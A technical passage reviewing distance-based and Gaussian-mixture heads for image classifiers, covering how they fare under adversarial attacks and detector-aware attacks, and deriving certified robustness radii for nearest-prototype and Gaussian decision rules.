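where θ is the angle between z and the weight vector w, and γ the angle between δ and w. By the triangle inequality, the distance from z to a centroid μ changes by at most the fraction ‖δ‖/‖z − μ‖. The distance is at least ‖z‖·sin φ, where φ is the angle between z and μ. Combining these, the linear score always changes by the larger fraction if

|cos θ| / |sin φ| ≤ |cos γ|

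Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. That makes cos θ small and sin φ close to 1, so the condition almost always holds for random features.

Real features are not random, so Wang measured the angles on the ImageNet validation set. In a ResNet-50 with a linear head, the features were on average 66.8 degrees from the weight vector of the correct class (standard deviation 5.6) and 90.0 degrees from the weight vectors of wrong classes (standard deviation 3.0). In a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 head, the averages were 74.3 degrees for the correct class and 101.3 degrees for wrong classes.

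For the correct class, these averages give a ratio of 0.394/0.963, or 0.41, so the condition holds if the attack moves the features in a direction within about 66 degrees of the weight vector or its opposite. For example, if two weight vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, an attack that moves the features straight from one toward the other meets the condition, because its direction is at 45 degrees to the line along each vector. For wrong classes, cos θ is close to zero, so the condition holds for nearly any attack.

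Wang infers that the ℓ2 head's insensitivity protects it from attacks but also makes it worse at telling similar classes apart, while a linear head has the opposite strengths.

### Why relative sensitivity does not measure robustness

The inequality is correct, but it applies to each score separately, while a prediction depends on how the scores compare. Nearest-centroid decisions are linear in the features, so for any ℓ2 head with fixed centroids μ_k, a linear head with weights 2μ_k and biases −‖μ_k‖² predicts the same class for every z. The two heads can have very different sensitivities by Wang's measure, yet any adversarial example for one is also an adversarial example for the other.

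If two centroids are at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the features are at (0.6, 0.4, 10), the linear scores are 0.6 and 0.4 and the distances are 10.016 and 10.036, so both heads choose class 1. Moving the features to (0.5, 0.5, 10) puts both heads exactly at the boundary. The linear scores change by 17% and 25%, but the distances change by only about 0.1%, because the third coordinate contributes a large amount to both. That contribution doesn't affect which distance is smaller.

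The result for wrong classes has a similar flaw. If the features are almost perpendicular to a weight vector, the score is close to zero, so even a harmless change is large relative to it. A score that rises from 0.01 to 0.03 has tripled, but this doesn't affect the prediction if the correct class scores 20. Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers individual logits and leaves open the effect on the overall prediction.

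A different head can still affect robustness, either because training with it produces a different encoder or because it places the decision boundaries elsewhere. Wang's main experiments used a frozen encoder, so any effect on robustness had to come from where the new head places the boundaries or how it uses the rest of the batch.

### Hybrid prototypes and dependence on the batch

Wang's method, Hybrid Prototype Mixing, keeps the network's linear head and adds an ℓ2 head behind it. The centroids of the new head come from two sources:

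- **Dataset prototypes** are running averages of each class's features, collected during fine-tuning with the true labels. Each batch of 64 images contributes 2% of the new average on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.
- **Batch prototypes** are averages over the images now in the batch. The linear head predicts a class for each image, and the prototype of a class is the average feature vector of the images assigned to it.

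A learned linear map combines the two into one hybrid prototype per class, and the network predicts the class whose hybrid prototype is nearest. Assigning each image to a single class has no useful gradient, so training uses a straight-through estimator. This estimator makes hard assignments when computing the output but uses the gradient of the softmax probabilities when updating the network.

The class assigned to an image therefore depends partly on the other images in its batch, so the same unaltered image could be classified as a cat in one batch and a dog in another. In a batch of 64 images with ten equally common classes, each batch prototype is the average of about six images' features. Replacing one of six images moves that average by a sixth of the distance between the old and new features.

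On ImageNet, by contrast, the new head learns hardly anything from neighboring images and mainly receives the linear head's prediction indirectly. At least 936 of the 1,000 classes have no image in a batch of 64, and the formula sets their batch prototypes to zero. If images arrive at random and predictions are spread evenly, about 94% of images are the only one in the batch with their predicted class, so the batch prototype of that class is the image's own feature vector.

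Because of this dependence, an attacker who controls several images in a batch might also change the prediction for another image without altering it. A per-image perturbation budget doesn't account for this. Any report of robust accuracy for such a network should therefore state the batch size and composition. Wang reports no tests on single images, on attacked images among clean ones, or on batches where the attacker chose the other images to do the most damage, though all three would be useful.

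### Attacks through surrogate models

Wang recognized that ordinary attacks would overstate the robustness of this design. A small change to an image can switch its assignment and change the prototypes abruptly, so the gradient at one step may be useless at the next. In preliminary experiments, a version that relied on batch prototypes alone seemed robust, but adversarial examples made on the linear head defeated it.

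Wang therefore attacks two smoother surrogates for the real network: the original network with its linear head, and the hybrid network with softmax probabilities in place of hard assignments. Wang runs AutoAttack's two versions of PGD on the surrogates, tests the resulting images on the real network, and also runs Square Attack directly on the real network.

Attacking the hybrid networks through surrogates is a serious attempt to get around masked gradients, but the comparison with the original networks remains uneven because PGD attacks those directly. An image pushed just past a surrogate's boundary may still be on the correct side of the hybrid network's slightly different boundary. Some of the gain could therefore come from attacks failing to transfer.

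Wang also defines the final result as the lowest accuracy under any single attack in the set. This is more lenient than AutoAttack's image-by-image rule. If two attacks each fool the classifier on 25% of the images, but not the same ones, the lowest accuracy is 75%, though fewer than 75% of the images withstand both attacks.

To save computation, Wang used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, ran 40 attack steps instead of 100, and left out the FAB attack. Wang estimates that these changes raise the reported accuracies by about 0.5 points for all models.

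### Gains on strong networks

Wang added the new head to networks from RobustBench, the public leaderboard, and fine-tuned only the head on attacked images, for one epoch on CIFAR-10 and two on the other datasets. The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were:

| Rank on RobustBench | Architecture | Clean, before and after | Robust, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7 → 91.9 | 74.1 → 76.4 |
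| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.4 → 92.0 | 71.3 → 72.9 |
| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.9 → 91.8 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| 43 | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.3 → 82.8 | 58.0 → 63.6 |

On CIFAR-100, the gains were between 0.4 and 1.8 points. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, they were between 1.5 and 2.7.

For the strongest CIFAR-10 network, the gain of 2.3 points amounts to about 58 of the 2,500 images tested, and clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. All four networks lost clean accuracy, and the one that lost the most also gained the most robustness. Part of the effect may therefore be the familiar trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The experiments lack a control in which the original linear head is fine-tuned for the same number of epochs with the same loss, which would show how much of the gain comes from extra training.

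The ablation used the ImageNet network that ranked first on RobustBench, a Swin-L transformer:

| Head | Clean | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear head | 78.5 | 58.3 |
| Full hybrid method | 78.0 | 60.6 |
| Without dataset prototypes | 78.4 | 58.4 |
| Without the learned mixing | 78.2 | 58.8 |
| Distance rule alone | 76.5 | 55.1 |
| Hybrid prototypes with inner products | 73.1 | 55.3 |

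Without dataset prototypes or mixing, the ℓ2 head was 3.2 points less robust than the linear head it replaced. Wang attributes this to the limited ability of distances to separate 1,000 classes. The result still contradicts the simple claim that distance makes a classifier more robust, and nearly all of the gain depends on using both prototypes and mixing.

Replacing distances with inner products in the full method lowered robust accuracy by 5.3 points and clean accuracy by almost five. This may reflect a missing offset more than a property of distance. An inner product ranks classes in the same way as a distance only if the offset −½‖μ_k‖² is included, and omitting it favors classes with long prototypes. The drop in clean accuracy suggests that this happened.

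### The claim for ℓ2 heads without adversarial training

Wang began by testing networks trained without adversarial images. Under AutoAttack's version of PGD, a ResNet-34 with a linear head quickly lost its accuracy on CIFAR-10, while one with an ℓ2 head stayed accurate. Wang takes this as evidence that the ℓ2 head is inherently robust.

MMC had shown the same pattern. Its accuracy stayed high when that algorithm used cross-entropy but fell to zero when it used a scale-free loss. Wang's experiment should also be run with the scale-free loss, since the evidence reported with it does not rule out the same explanation.

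The same caution applies to a CIFAR-100 result, in which a plain ℓ2 head improved the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 by 4.6 points under the cross-entropy attack. The full hybrid method, which Wang considers the better design, gained only 0.8 points on that network under the complete evaluation. Cross-entropy attacks had also made adversarially trained MMC look more robust than it was.

### The RobustBench yardstick

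In Wang's list of June 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at 8/255 is the WideResNet-94-16 by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues. Wang measured 74.1% for it, but Wang's shorter tests run half a point high, so this corresponds to a leaderboard figure of about 73.6%. An older copy of the leaderboard table in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, supports this adjustment, since it lists the network now ranked fifth at 70.69%, while Wang measured 71.3%.

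Wang lists fully connected (ordinary linear) heads for all four CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison, including the leader, and for the four ImageNet networks. Their robustness comes from something other than the head. The fifth-ranked CIFAR-10 network trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, and Wang puts the computation behind the CIFAR-10 leader at more than 10²¹ operations.

Adversarially trained MMC (43.5%) and Adv-DPNP (49.2%) score far below these figures, but they used a ResNet-32 and a ResNet-18 and much less data. The gap between them and the leader is therefore little evidence about the heads, but it does show that a gain of one or two points from a head is small compared with what larger encoders and more training can achieve.

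If Wang's 76.4% held up under the same tests as the RobustBench leader's result, a distance-based head would rank above the leader. RobustBench's maintainers welcome adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate. Such a test of the hybrid head would attack the complete network with the batch fixed in advance, and compare the result with that of a linear head fine-tuned on the same frozen encoder.

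## Tests of rejecting images by feature likelihood

A classifier can reject attacked images instead of trying to classify them correctly. Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so even an image unlike anything in the training set gets a class, often with high confidence. A Gaussian mixture head can also compute how likely the image's features are under each class's Gaussians, and reject the image if the likelihood is low for every class. An attacker then has to make an image that the classifier both accepts and misclassifies.

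### The rejection rule

Suppose every class has identity covariance and the head has chosen class k. Up to a constant factor, the likelihood of the features is

ℓ(z) = exp(−½‖z − μ_k‖²)

and the classifier rejects the image if ℓ(z) < τ. This is the same as rejecting features that lie further than r = √(−2 log τ) from the centroid. Designers usually set the threshold τ by deciding what share of genuine images they are willing to reject, known as the false-positive rate.

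For example, take two equally common classes with centroids (0, 0) and (6, 0). In two dimensions, exactly a fraction τ of a Gaussian's points have a likelihood below τ, so τ = 0.01 rejects 1% of genuine images and gives r = 3.03. A feature vector at (0, 5) has squared distances of 25 and 61 from the centroids. The class probabilities depend only on the difference between these squared distances, which makes the log-probability of class 1 higher by 18 and the classifier more than 99.99999% confident in that class. But the likelihood also depends on how large the distances are. Here it is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, so the rule rejects the image.

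The rule can also accept an image whose class is uncertain. At (3.01, 0), the classifier gives class 2 a probability of only 51%, but the likelihood is 0.011, just above the threshold. An attacker who starts at the centroid of class 1 therefore needs to move the features only just past the class boundary, the same distance as without the detector.

Rejection adds protection in this setting only if the distance D between centroids is more than 2r. The attacker then has to move the features by D − r instead of D/2. With D = 14.9 and the same r, that is 11.9 units instead of 7.45. For features that start on their own centroid, rejection can at most double the required distance, however tight the threshold.

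### Detection with the 2018 Gaussian mixture loss

In 2018, Wan and colleagues tested this rule on MNIST with networks trained with softmax loss, center loss or their Gaussian mixture loss. They attacked all 10,000 test images using FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.3. All three classifiers had error rates between 82% and 85% under attack, so any protection had to come from detecting the attacked images.

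The measure of detection was the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where the share of attacked images accepted equals the share of clean images rejected. It was 3.1% for the Gaussian mixture loss, 10.2% for center loss and 37.7% for softmax. Even at 3.1%, the Gaussian mixture network would reject about eight times as many clean digits as it misclassifies.

FGSM raised the classification loss without accounting for the likelihood. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could in theory optimize both. They tried a targeted version of FGSM that lowers the full training loss for the second most probable class, which also pulls the features toward that class's centroid. The equal error rate rose only to 4.3%, but a single-step attack cannot adjust its direction to bring the features inside a small target region. They report no iterative version.

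The comparison also put softmax at a disadvantage. Softmax has no likelihood of its own, so they used its highest linear score instead. Later in 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues described a fairer alternative, the Mahalanobis detector, which fits Gaussians to the features of an ordinary network after training. It computes the average feature vector μ_k of each class and one shared covariance Σ, and scores a new image by

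min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_k)

A large value means the features fit no class. The full method computes such scores at several layers and combines them with a small trained classifier. The method requires no new head or training loss, so a Gaussian mixture loss is worth using only if it detects more than this method does.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Wan and colleagues tested their revised loss more thoroughly in 2020. They replaced the mixture's own likelihood with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump around the features of each training image and averages the bumps at the point in question. Their experiments covered three kinds of attacker:

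- one who knows the network but not the detector
- one who knows both
- one who knows the detection method but has to craft images on a different network

The informed attack comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). It adds a penalty whenever an image's density falls below the median for training images, so a fully successful attack produces an image with a density at least as high as that of half the training images.

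The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Detection scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), in percent. An AUC is the chance that a random genuine image is scored as more typical than a random attacked one, so 50 is no better than guessing. BIM is an iterative version of FGSM. I-defender, like the Mahalanobis detector, fits Gaussians to an already trained network. Reverse cross-entropy is another training loss designed for detection.

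| Method | FGSM, unaware | BIM, unaware | C&W, unaware | C&W, informed | Success rate of informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, kernel density | 71.2 | 60.2 | 76.5 | 53.8 | 100 |
| I-defender | 87.6 | 79.0 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reverse cross-entropy, kernel density | 98.0 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 64.6 | 88.0 |
| Gaussian mixture (2020), kernel density | 99.3 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 70.1 |

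When attackers are unaware of the detector, training with the new loss allows almost perfect detection of adversarial images, much better than fitting Gaussians after training. The FGSM test was easy, though, because its perturbation limit of 0.1, about 26/255, is three times the usual size. On ImageNet, the AUC was between 92.6 and 99.5, also against an attacker unaware of the detector.

The result changes when the attacker knows about the detector. The informed attack succeeded on 70% of images, even though it required each image's feature density to be at least the median for genuine training images. A detector with its threshold at that median would accept these attacks while rejecting about half of all genuine training images.

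The reported AUC of 84.3 is hard to reconcile with this success rate. If genuine test images have about the same feature likelihoods as training images, at most half of them can have a higher likelihood than a successful attack. Even if every failed attack had a lower likelihood than every genuine image, the AUC could reach only about 65 (0.701 × 50 + 0.299 × 100). Either the test images had much higher likelihoods than the training images, or the two figures were computed on different sets of attacked images.

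The new loss did force the informed attack to change the images more, by an average of 7.8 per pixel value compared with 1.3 for softmax. These figures must be on a scale of 0 to 255, because they would be impossible on a scale of 0 to 1. A change of 7.8 has about the same ℓ2 norm as changing every value by 8/255, so the changes were still small. When the attacker crafted the images on a different network, the AUC was 94.7 with the new loss and 75.0 with softmax.

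### Imitating the features of a genuine image

An informed attacker has a simple strategy against any detector that looks only at the features. The attacker picks a genuine image x_t of another class that the classifier accepts, and changes the image x′ within the budget to minimize

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

If x′ and x_t have the same feature vector, they also get the same predicted class, likelihood and any other value computed from that vector. The detector can therefore reject x′ only if it also rejects x_t. When the match is perfect, the detection rate can't exceed the false-positive rate on the images the attacker imitates.

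Centroid heads make it even easier for an attacker to choose target features, because the centroid μ_t is the most likely point of its class. The attack that later broke the Max-Mahalanobis center loss minimized the distance to this centroid. Its success shows that features can cross the decision boundary, but not how close they came to the centroid. Compact clusters do allow a tighter likelihood threshold, which forces the attacker to bring the features closer to the centroid.

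In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Their attacks had to meet the demanding standard of leaving each detector no better than random guessing. They note that in practice a defender would need a false-positive rate well below 1%, and an attacker might be satisfied with far fewer successes.

For detectors that are themselves neural networks, they treated "rejected" as one more class, with the logit

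h_reject = (D(x) + 1)·max_i h_i

where D(x) is positive when the detector flags the image. As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, "rejected" wins exactly when the detector objects. The C&W attack can then treat the classifier and detector as a single network.

One of these detectors used the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network and caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Carlini and Wagner retrained it on examples from their C&W attack, which was not designed to evade it. The retrained detector caught 81% of those examples but also rejected 28% of genuine images. When they used knowledge of the detector to design an attack, that attack evaded it every time, and the average change to the image grew only from 0.169 to 0.227.

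The ten detectors also included a kernel density detector on ordinary networks, the same kind of detector used in the 2020 experiments. Attackers had to make changes 85% larger to evade it on MNIST, but no larger on CIFAR-10. None of the ten doubled the required change on either dataset.

MNIST can also make detection look easier than it is. The border pixels of genuine digits are almost always black, and attacks often change them. Carlini and Wagner found that this explained why one detector, based on principal components, seemed to work on MNIST. The difference between genuine and attacked images vanished on CIFAR-10. The 2018 Gaussian mixture experiment tested one-step attacks, which can change border pixels, on MNIST alone, so its low error rates may depend partly on the black borders.

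Tramèr and colleagues used the imitation strategy in 2020 against a detector by Kevin Roth and colleagues. The detector adds noise to an image and checks how the logits shift. The attack changed CIFAR-10 images, within a perturbation limit of 8/255, so that their logits matched those of a genuine image from another class. It always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 10% to 17% of the images, depending on its settings. When the attack also averaged its gradients over the added noise, the detector caught none.

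These results come from encoders without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues note that matching another image's logits is hard on adversarially trained networks, and they leave open how well this detector would work on such a network. An encoder that limits how far an attacker can move the features would also make it harder to move them into the accepted region of another class.

### Checking the image as well as the features

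Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, proposed a detector that imitating features does not automatically defeat. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that rebuilds it from the compressed features. Theirs has one Gaussian per class, and training minimizes

‖x − g(z + noise)‖² + λ‖z − μ_y‖²

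where g is the decoder. The centroids are unit vectors along different axes, which puts them √2 apart. For MNIST, the noise has a variance of 1/3000, so the centroids are about 77 standard deviations apart.

The classifier rejects an image if its features are too far from the nearest centroid or if the image the decoder rebuilds from those features differs too much from the input. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a 7 so that its features land among those of the 3s. The decoder then produces a 3, and the classifier rejects the input because the 3 differs too much from the altered 7. To pass both checks, the attacker would have to find features among those of the 3s that the decoder turns into a 7.

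The checks rejected 1.8% of clean MNIST digits and 2.6% of SVHN images. On SVHN, the share of wrong answers fell only from 4.9% to 4.6%, so the classifier would have labeled about six in seven of the rejected images correctly. Ghosh and colleagues recover some rejected images by searching for the features whose rebuilt image is closest to the input. On MNIST, this search correctly classified 110 of the 181 rejected clean images.

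Attacks aimed only at the encoder rarely got past the decoder. FGSM on MNIST caused wrong answers on at most 3.9% of images, and the classifier rejected all examples from PGD and a momentum attack on three datasets. Ghosh and colleagues recognized that these tests were not enough, so they designed an attack with full knowledge of the encoder, decoder and thresholds. It jointly minimized the reconstruction error, the distance to the target centroid and the size of the change to the image. They tried it on 1,000 images from each of MNIST and SVHN, targeting all nine wrong classes for each image, and none of the 9,000 attempts per dataset succeeded.

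The attack failed completely partly because it was weak. It penalized large changes but didn't forbid them, so it could in principle have turned a 7 into a genuine 3, which the classifier would usually accept, but it never did. The three terms had no adjustable weight like the one the C&W attack finds by binary search, and every run started from the unaltered image. The penalty may have been too strong, or the search may have got stuck.

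The idea is still most plausible on MNIST, where a good decoder can reconstruct each digit sharply. When Ghosh and colleagues let the amount of noise in the features vary, the reconstructed images became blurry, the reconstruction threshold had to rise, and detection became much worse. Natural images are harder to reconstruct accurately, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not scale to ImageNet.

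### Li and colleagues' generative classifier

Independent researchers did attack a related classifier, which Yingzhen Li and colleagues proposed in 2019. For each possible class, the model encodes the image, draws ten random feature vectors, and rebuilds both the image and the label from them. Each class's score combines four terms, including how well the model rebuilds the image and label. For CIFAR-10, the model works on features from a pretrained VGG network instead of pixels. A detector then rejects an image if its class probabilities differ too much from the average for training images of the predicted class.

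Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the original attacks left some accuracy on MNIST even at a budget of 0.5, a sign that the attacks were failing. They found that only the label term varied much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone, averaged over 100 random feature vectors instead of ten, reduced accuracy to below 5% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Although this attack was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images.

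Attacking the detector's formula directly was slow and didn't work. On CIFAR-10, an attack that matched an image's VGG features to those of a genuine image from another class fooled the classifier and detector together every time. The whole model starts from those features, so it could no longer tell the two images apart.

On MNIST, the combined attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The failures seem to come from the model's randomness, which makes it misclassify even clean digits in 5% to 10% of repeated attempts. With the random numbers fixed, the attack succeeded on every image. This shows that a generative model provides little protection when it works only on the features of an ordinary network. The result doesn't apply directly to the design by Ghosh and colleagues, whose detector compares pixels.

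### Unfamiliar images without an attacker

A classifier may also receive images that belong to none of its classes, such as house numbers when it was trained on animals and vehicles. Unlike adversarial images, these are not optimized to imitate a known class, so a test for low likelihood has a better chance of detecting them.

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More*, tested this with fixed simplex centroids. (They are a different team from the designers of convolutional prototype learning.) They treat the squared distance to a centroid as an energy, with

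p(x, y) proportional to exp(−‖z − μ_y‖²/2γ²)

where γ² is the average spread of the features per coordinate. Training for classification alone gives the Max-Mahalanobis center loss again. Generative training adds a second term, which raises the energy of images that the network itself produces. To produce one, the algorithm draws a point from a class's Gaussian, starts from random pixels, and changes them by gradient descent until their features approach that point. An attacker who imitates features does much the same, but starts from a real image and has a limited budget.

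The networks below were trained on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the AUC, from 0 to 1, for separating CIFAR-10 test images from the unfamiliar set. CelebA contains faces, and the blended images combine CIFAR-10 pictures. Glow models pixel likelihood directly, while JEM derives a likelihood from an ordinary softmax classifier.

| Score | SVHN | Blended CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
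| Likelihood, Glow | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Likelihood, JEM | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Likelihood, generative Max-Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Highest class probability, generative Max-Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Highest class probability, softmax Wide-ResNet | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

Likelihood computed from features works far better for rejecting images than likelihood computed from pixels, which was almost always higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images. In the Max-Mahalanobis network, feature likelihood also works at least as well as the highest class probability on all four sets. It works much better on faces, because the highest class probability was often higher for faces than for CIFAR-10 images.

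An ordinary softmax network's highest probability still did better on three of the four sets, and clearly better on house numbers. Feature likelihood is a reasonable way to detect unfamiliar images, but these results don't show that a classifier needs a Gaussian head to do so.

Yang and colleagues also attacked their classifier but did not test rejection. Under 40-step PGD, its accuracy was 56.3% at a budget of 4/255 and 55.0% at 32/255, a suspiciously small drop for an eightfold larger budget. The C&W attack raised the error rate to almost 100%. It needed an average change of 1.69 for untargeted attacks with 100 iterations and 1.55 for targeted attacks with 1,000. An untargeted attack should never need a larger change than a targeted one, so the shorter attack stopped before finding the smallest change, and 1.69 overstates the change required.

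## Proved robustness for distance-based classifiers

Attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. A certificate proves that no change below a stated size alters the prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and whose certificate covers the whole perturbation budget, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Certificates for deep networks are hard to compute, but those for a nearest-centroid rule can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

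### Two certificates for a nearest-centroid rule

Let d₊ be the distance from an input x to the nearest centroid of the correct class, w₊, and d₋ the distance to the nearest wrong centroid, w₋. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the triangle inequality limits the distance to w₊ to at most d₊ + r and keeps every wrong centroid at least d₋ − r away. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as d₊ + r < d₋ − r, or

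r < (d₋ − d₊)/2

Sascha Saralajew and colleagues published this certificate in 2020 for distances derived from a norm. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) showed that the proof requires only the triangle inequality, so the certificate holds for any distance that satisfies it, provided the classifier and the attacker's budget both use that distance.

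With Euclidean distance, we can calculate the exact distance to the boundary. The difference

‖x − w₋‖² − ‖x − w₊‖²

is linear in x and equals zero on the boundary. Its gradient has length 2‖w₊ − w₋‖, so the boundary is at a distance of

(d₋² − d₊²)/(2‖w₊ − w₋‖)

For example, if w₊ is at (0, 0), w₋ at (4, 0) and x at (0, 3), then d₊ = 3 and d₋ = 5, and the triangle inequality certifies a radius of 1. The boundary is the vertical line halfway between the centroids, so the exact distance from x to it is (25 − 9)/8 = 2.

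The exact distance is (d₊ + d₋)/‖w₊ − w₋‖ times the triangle bound. This factor is 1 when x lies on the segment between the centroids and grows as x moves away from both. The triangle bound therefore underestimates the exact distance by the largest factor for inputs that are far from every centroid.

The exact calculation has to include every wrong centroid, because the nearest one doesn't always have the nearest boundary. Suppose another wrong class has its centroid at (0, 9). It is 6 units from x, farther than w₋, but its boundary with w₊ is 1.5 units from x, so the certified radius falls from 2 to 1.5.

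A classifier that uses Euclidean distance can also be certified for other kinds of budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, the ℓ1 norm of w₊ − w₋ (the sum of its absolute coordinates) replaces the Euclidean length in the formula. Classifiers that use ℓ1 distance are harder to certify. Voráček and Hein prove that, for these classifiers, finding the smallest ℓ1 or ℓ2 change that alters the prediction is NP-hard even with two prototypes, so there is probably no efficient general method.

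### Certified accuracy on raw pixels

Saralajew and colleagues used no encoder, and neither did Voráček and Hein in their first experiments. Their prototypes are arrays of pixel values, so a certificate applies directly to changes in the image.

With several prototypes per class, an attacker has to bring the image closer to one wrong prototype than to any correct one. Voráček and Hein first calculate a lower bound on the distance this requires by considering one correct prototype at a time. If the boundary point they find also satisfies the conditions for the other correct prototypes, the bound is exact. Otherwise, they solve a quadratic program to find the exact distance. They also require the altered pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some attacks and so increases the certified radius.

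The lower bound is fast enough to use in training. Voráček and Hein move the prototypes to increase the average certified radius on the training images. They cap each image's contribution so that a few images with very large radii don't dominate the average.

They compared the certificates on MNIST, using a classifier with 400 prototypes per class. The average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.39 with the triangle inequality, 1.86 with the boundary formula, and 1.96 after adding the limits on pixel values. The exact average was 1.99. The second figure is nearly five times the first, which suggests that images typically lie far from their prototypes relative to the distance between right and wrong prototypes. So a classifier can have a large certified radius even if its classes are not compact.

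The choice of certificate also changed the reported accuracy of an existing classifier. Saralajew and colleagues had certified 34.4% accuracy for their MNIST classifier at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, which is about 14/255 per pixel when spread evenly. Voráček and Hein calculated the exact figure for the same classifier as 67.1%. The table gives certified accuracies on MNIST in percent:

| Classifier | Clean images | ℓ2 budget 1.58 | ℓ2 budget 2 |
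|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, Voráček and Hein | 97.3 | 73.0 | 56.1 |
| Prototypes, Saralajew and colleagues | 95.8 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| Nearest training image | 96.9 | 47.3 | 23.7 |
| Neural network with a bounded Lipschitz constant | 97.0 | 62.8 | Not reported |

At 1.58, the learned prototypes had a higher certified accuracy than any neural network with a deterministic certificate in the comparison. They may still be less robust than the network in the table, because their figure is exact, while the network's true robust accuracy lies between 62.8% and the 81.9% it kept under attack.

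Comparing raw pixels works poorly on natural images because two pictures of the same kind of object can have very different pixel values. On CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein's classifier had 49.2% clean accuracy and 41.9% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14). A network with local Lipschitz bounds had 77.4% clean and 60.7% certified accuracy.

### Certificates for a perceptual metric

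To classify CIFAR-10 more accurately, Voráček and Hein switched to LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgments of how similar two images look. LPIPS passes both images through a fixed network, here AlexNet, normalizes the outputs of several layers, and measures the Euclidean distance between them. Prototypes in this feature space gave 80.3% clean accuracy. At the LPIPS budget they used for comparison, certified accuracy was 40.5%, and accuracy under an attack designed for LPIPS was 70.3%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 9.8% accuracy under attack at the same budget.

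They tightened the certificate by excluding many feature vectors that no image can produce. AlexNet's outputs are never negative, and normalization gives them a fixed length at each position in the image, so an attacker can't move the features freely in every direction. Accounting for these constraints greatly increased the certified radius.

These certificates cover only changes that are small according to LPIPS. When Voráček and Hein measured the attacker's budget in pixels, the same classifier's accuracy under attack was 49% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, its accuracy under attack was 29%, while the raw-pixel classifier had a certified accuracy of 36.4%, although it was much less accurate on clean images. Evidently, a tiny change in pixel values can be large according to LPIPS.

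### Certificates for Gaussian heads

A Gaussian head whose classes have different covariances has curved boundaries, so the formula for a flat boundary doesn't apply. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, derive a replacement. They score class i by

−(x − μ_i)ᵀΣ_i⁻¹(x − μ_i) − log|Σ_i| + 2 log π_i

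which is twice the log-probability from Bayes' rule, up to a constant. Let m be the lead of the predicted class p over the runner-up. A change δ to the input can reduce this lead in two ways. One part of the reduction grows with the length of δ, at a rate of at most 2c, where c is the largest value of

‖Σ_p⁻¹(x − μ_p) − Σ_i⁻¹(x − μ_i)‖

over the other classes i. The other part comes from the curvature and grows with the square of the length. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrices Σ_i⁻¹ − Σ_p⁻¹. After the change, the lead is at least

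m − 2c‖δ‖ + λ‖δ‖²

If λ is negative, this stays positive for any change shorter than

m / (c + √(c² − λm))

If λ is zero or positive, the certificate drops the curvature term and gives m/(2c). For two equally common classes with identity covariances, this is the exact formula for a nearest-centroid rule. In the example above, m = 16 and c = 4, so the radius is again 2.

The earlier example of a tight class at (0, 0) and a wide class at (4, 0), with scores −2‖z‖² and −‖z − (4, 0)‖², shows how close the bound is to the true distance. At the tight centroid, m = 16, c = 4 and λ = −1, which gives a radius of 1.66, the exact distance to the circular boundary. At the wide centroid, m = 32, c = 8 and λ = 1. The certificate gives 2, although the boundary is 2.34 units away, because it ignores curvature that favors the defender.

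This certificate describes the classifier's boundaries and holds whether or not the data are Gaussian. The distribution matters for a different question: how many inputs lie far enough from a boundary. For two equally common Gaussian classes with identity covariance and means D apart, an ℓ2 attacker with budget ε succeeds when the input's signed distance from the boundary, which has mean D/2 and variance 1, is below ε. The robust error of the nearest-centroid rule is therefore

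Φ(ε − D/2)

At D = 10 and ε = 1, this is Φ(−4), or about 0.003%.

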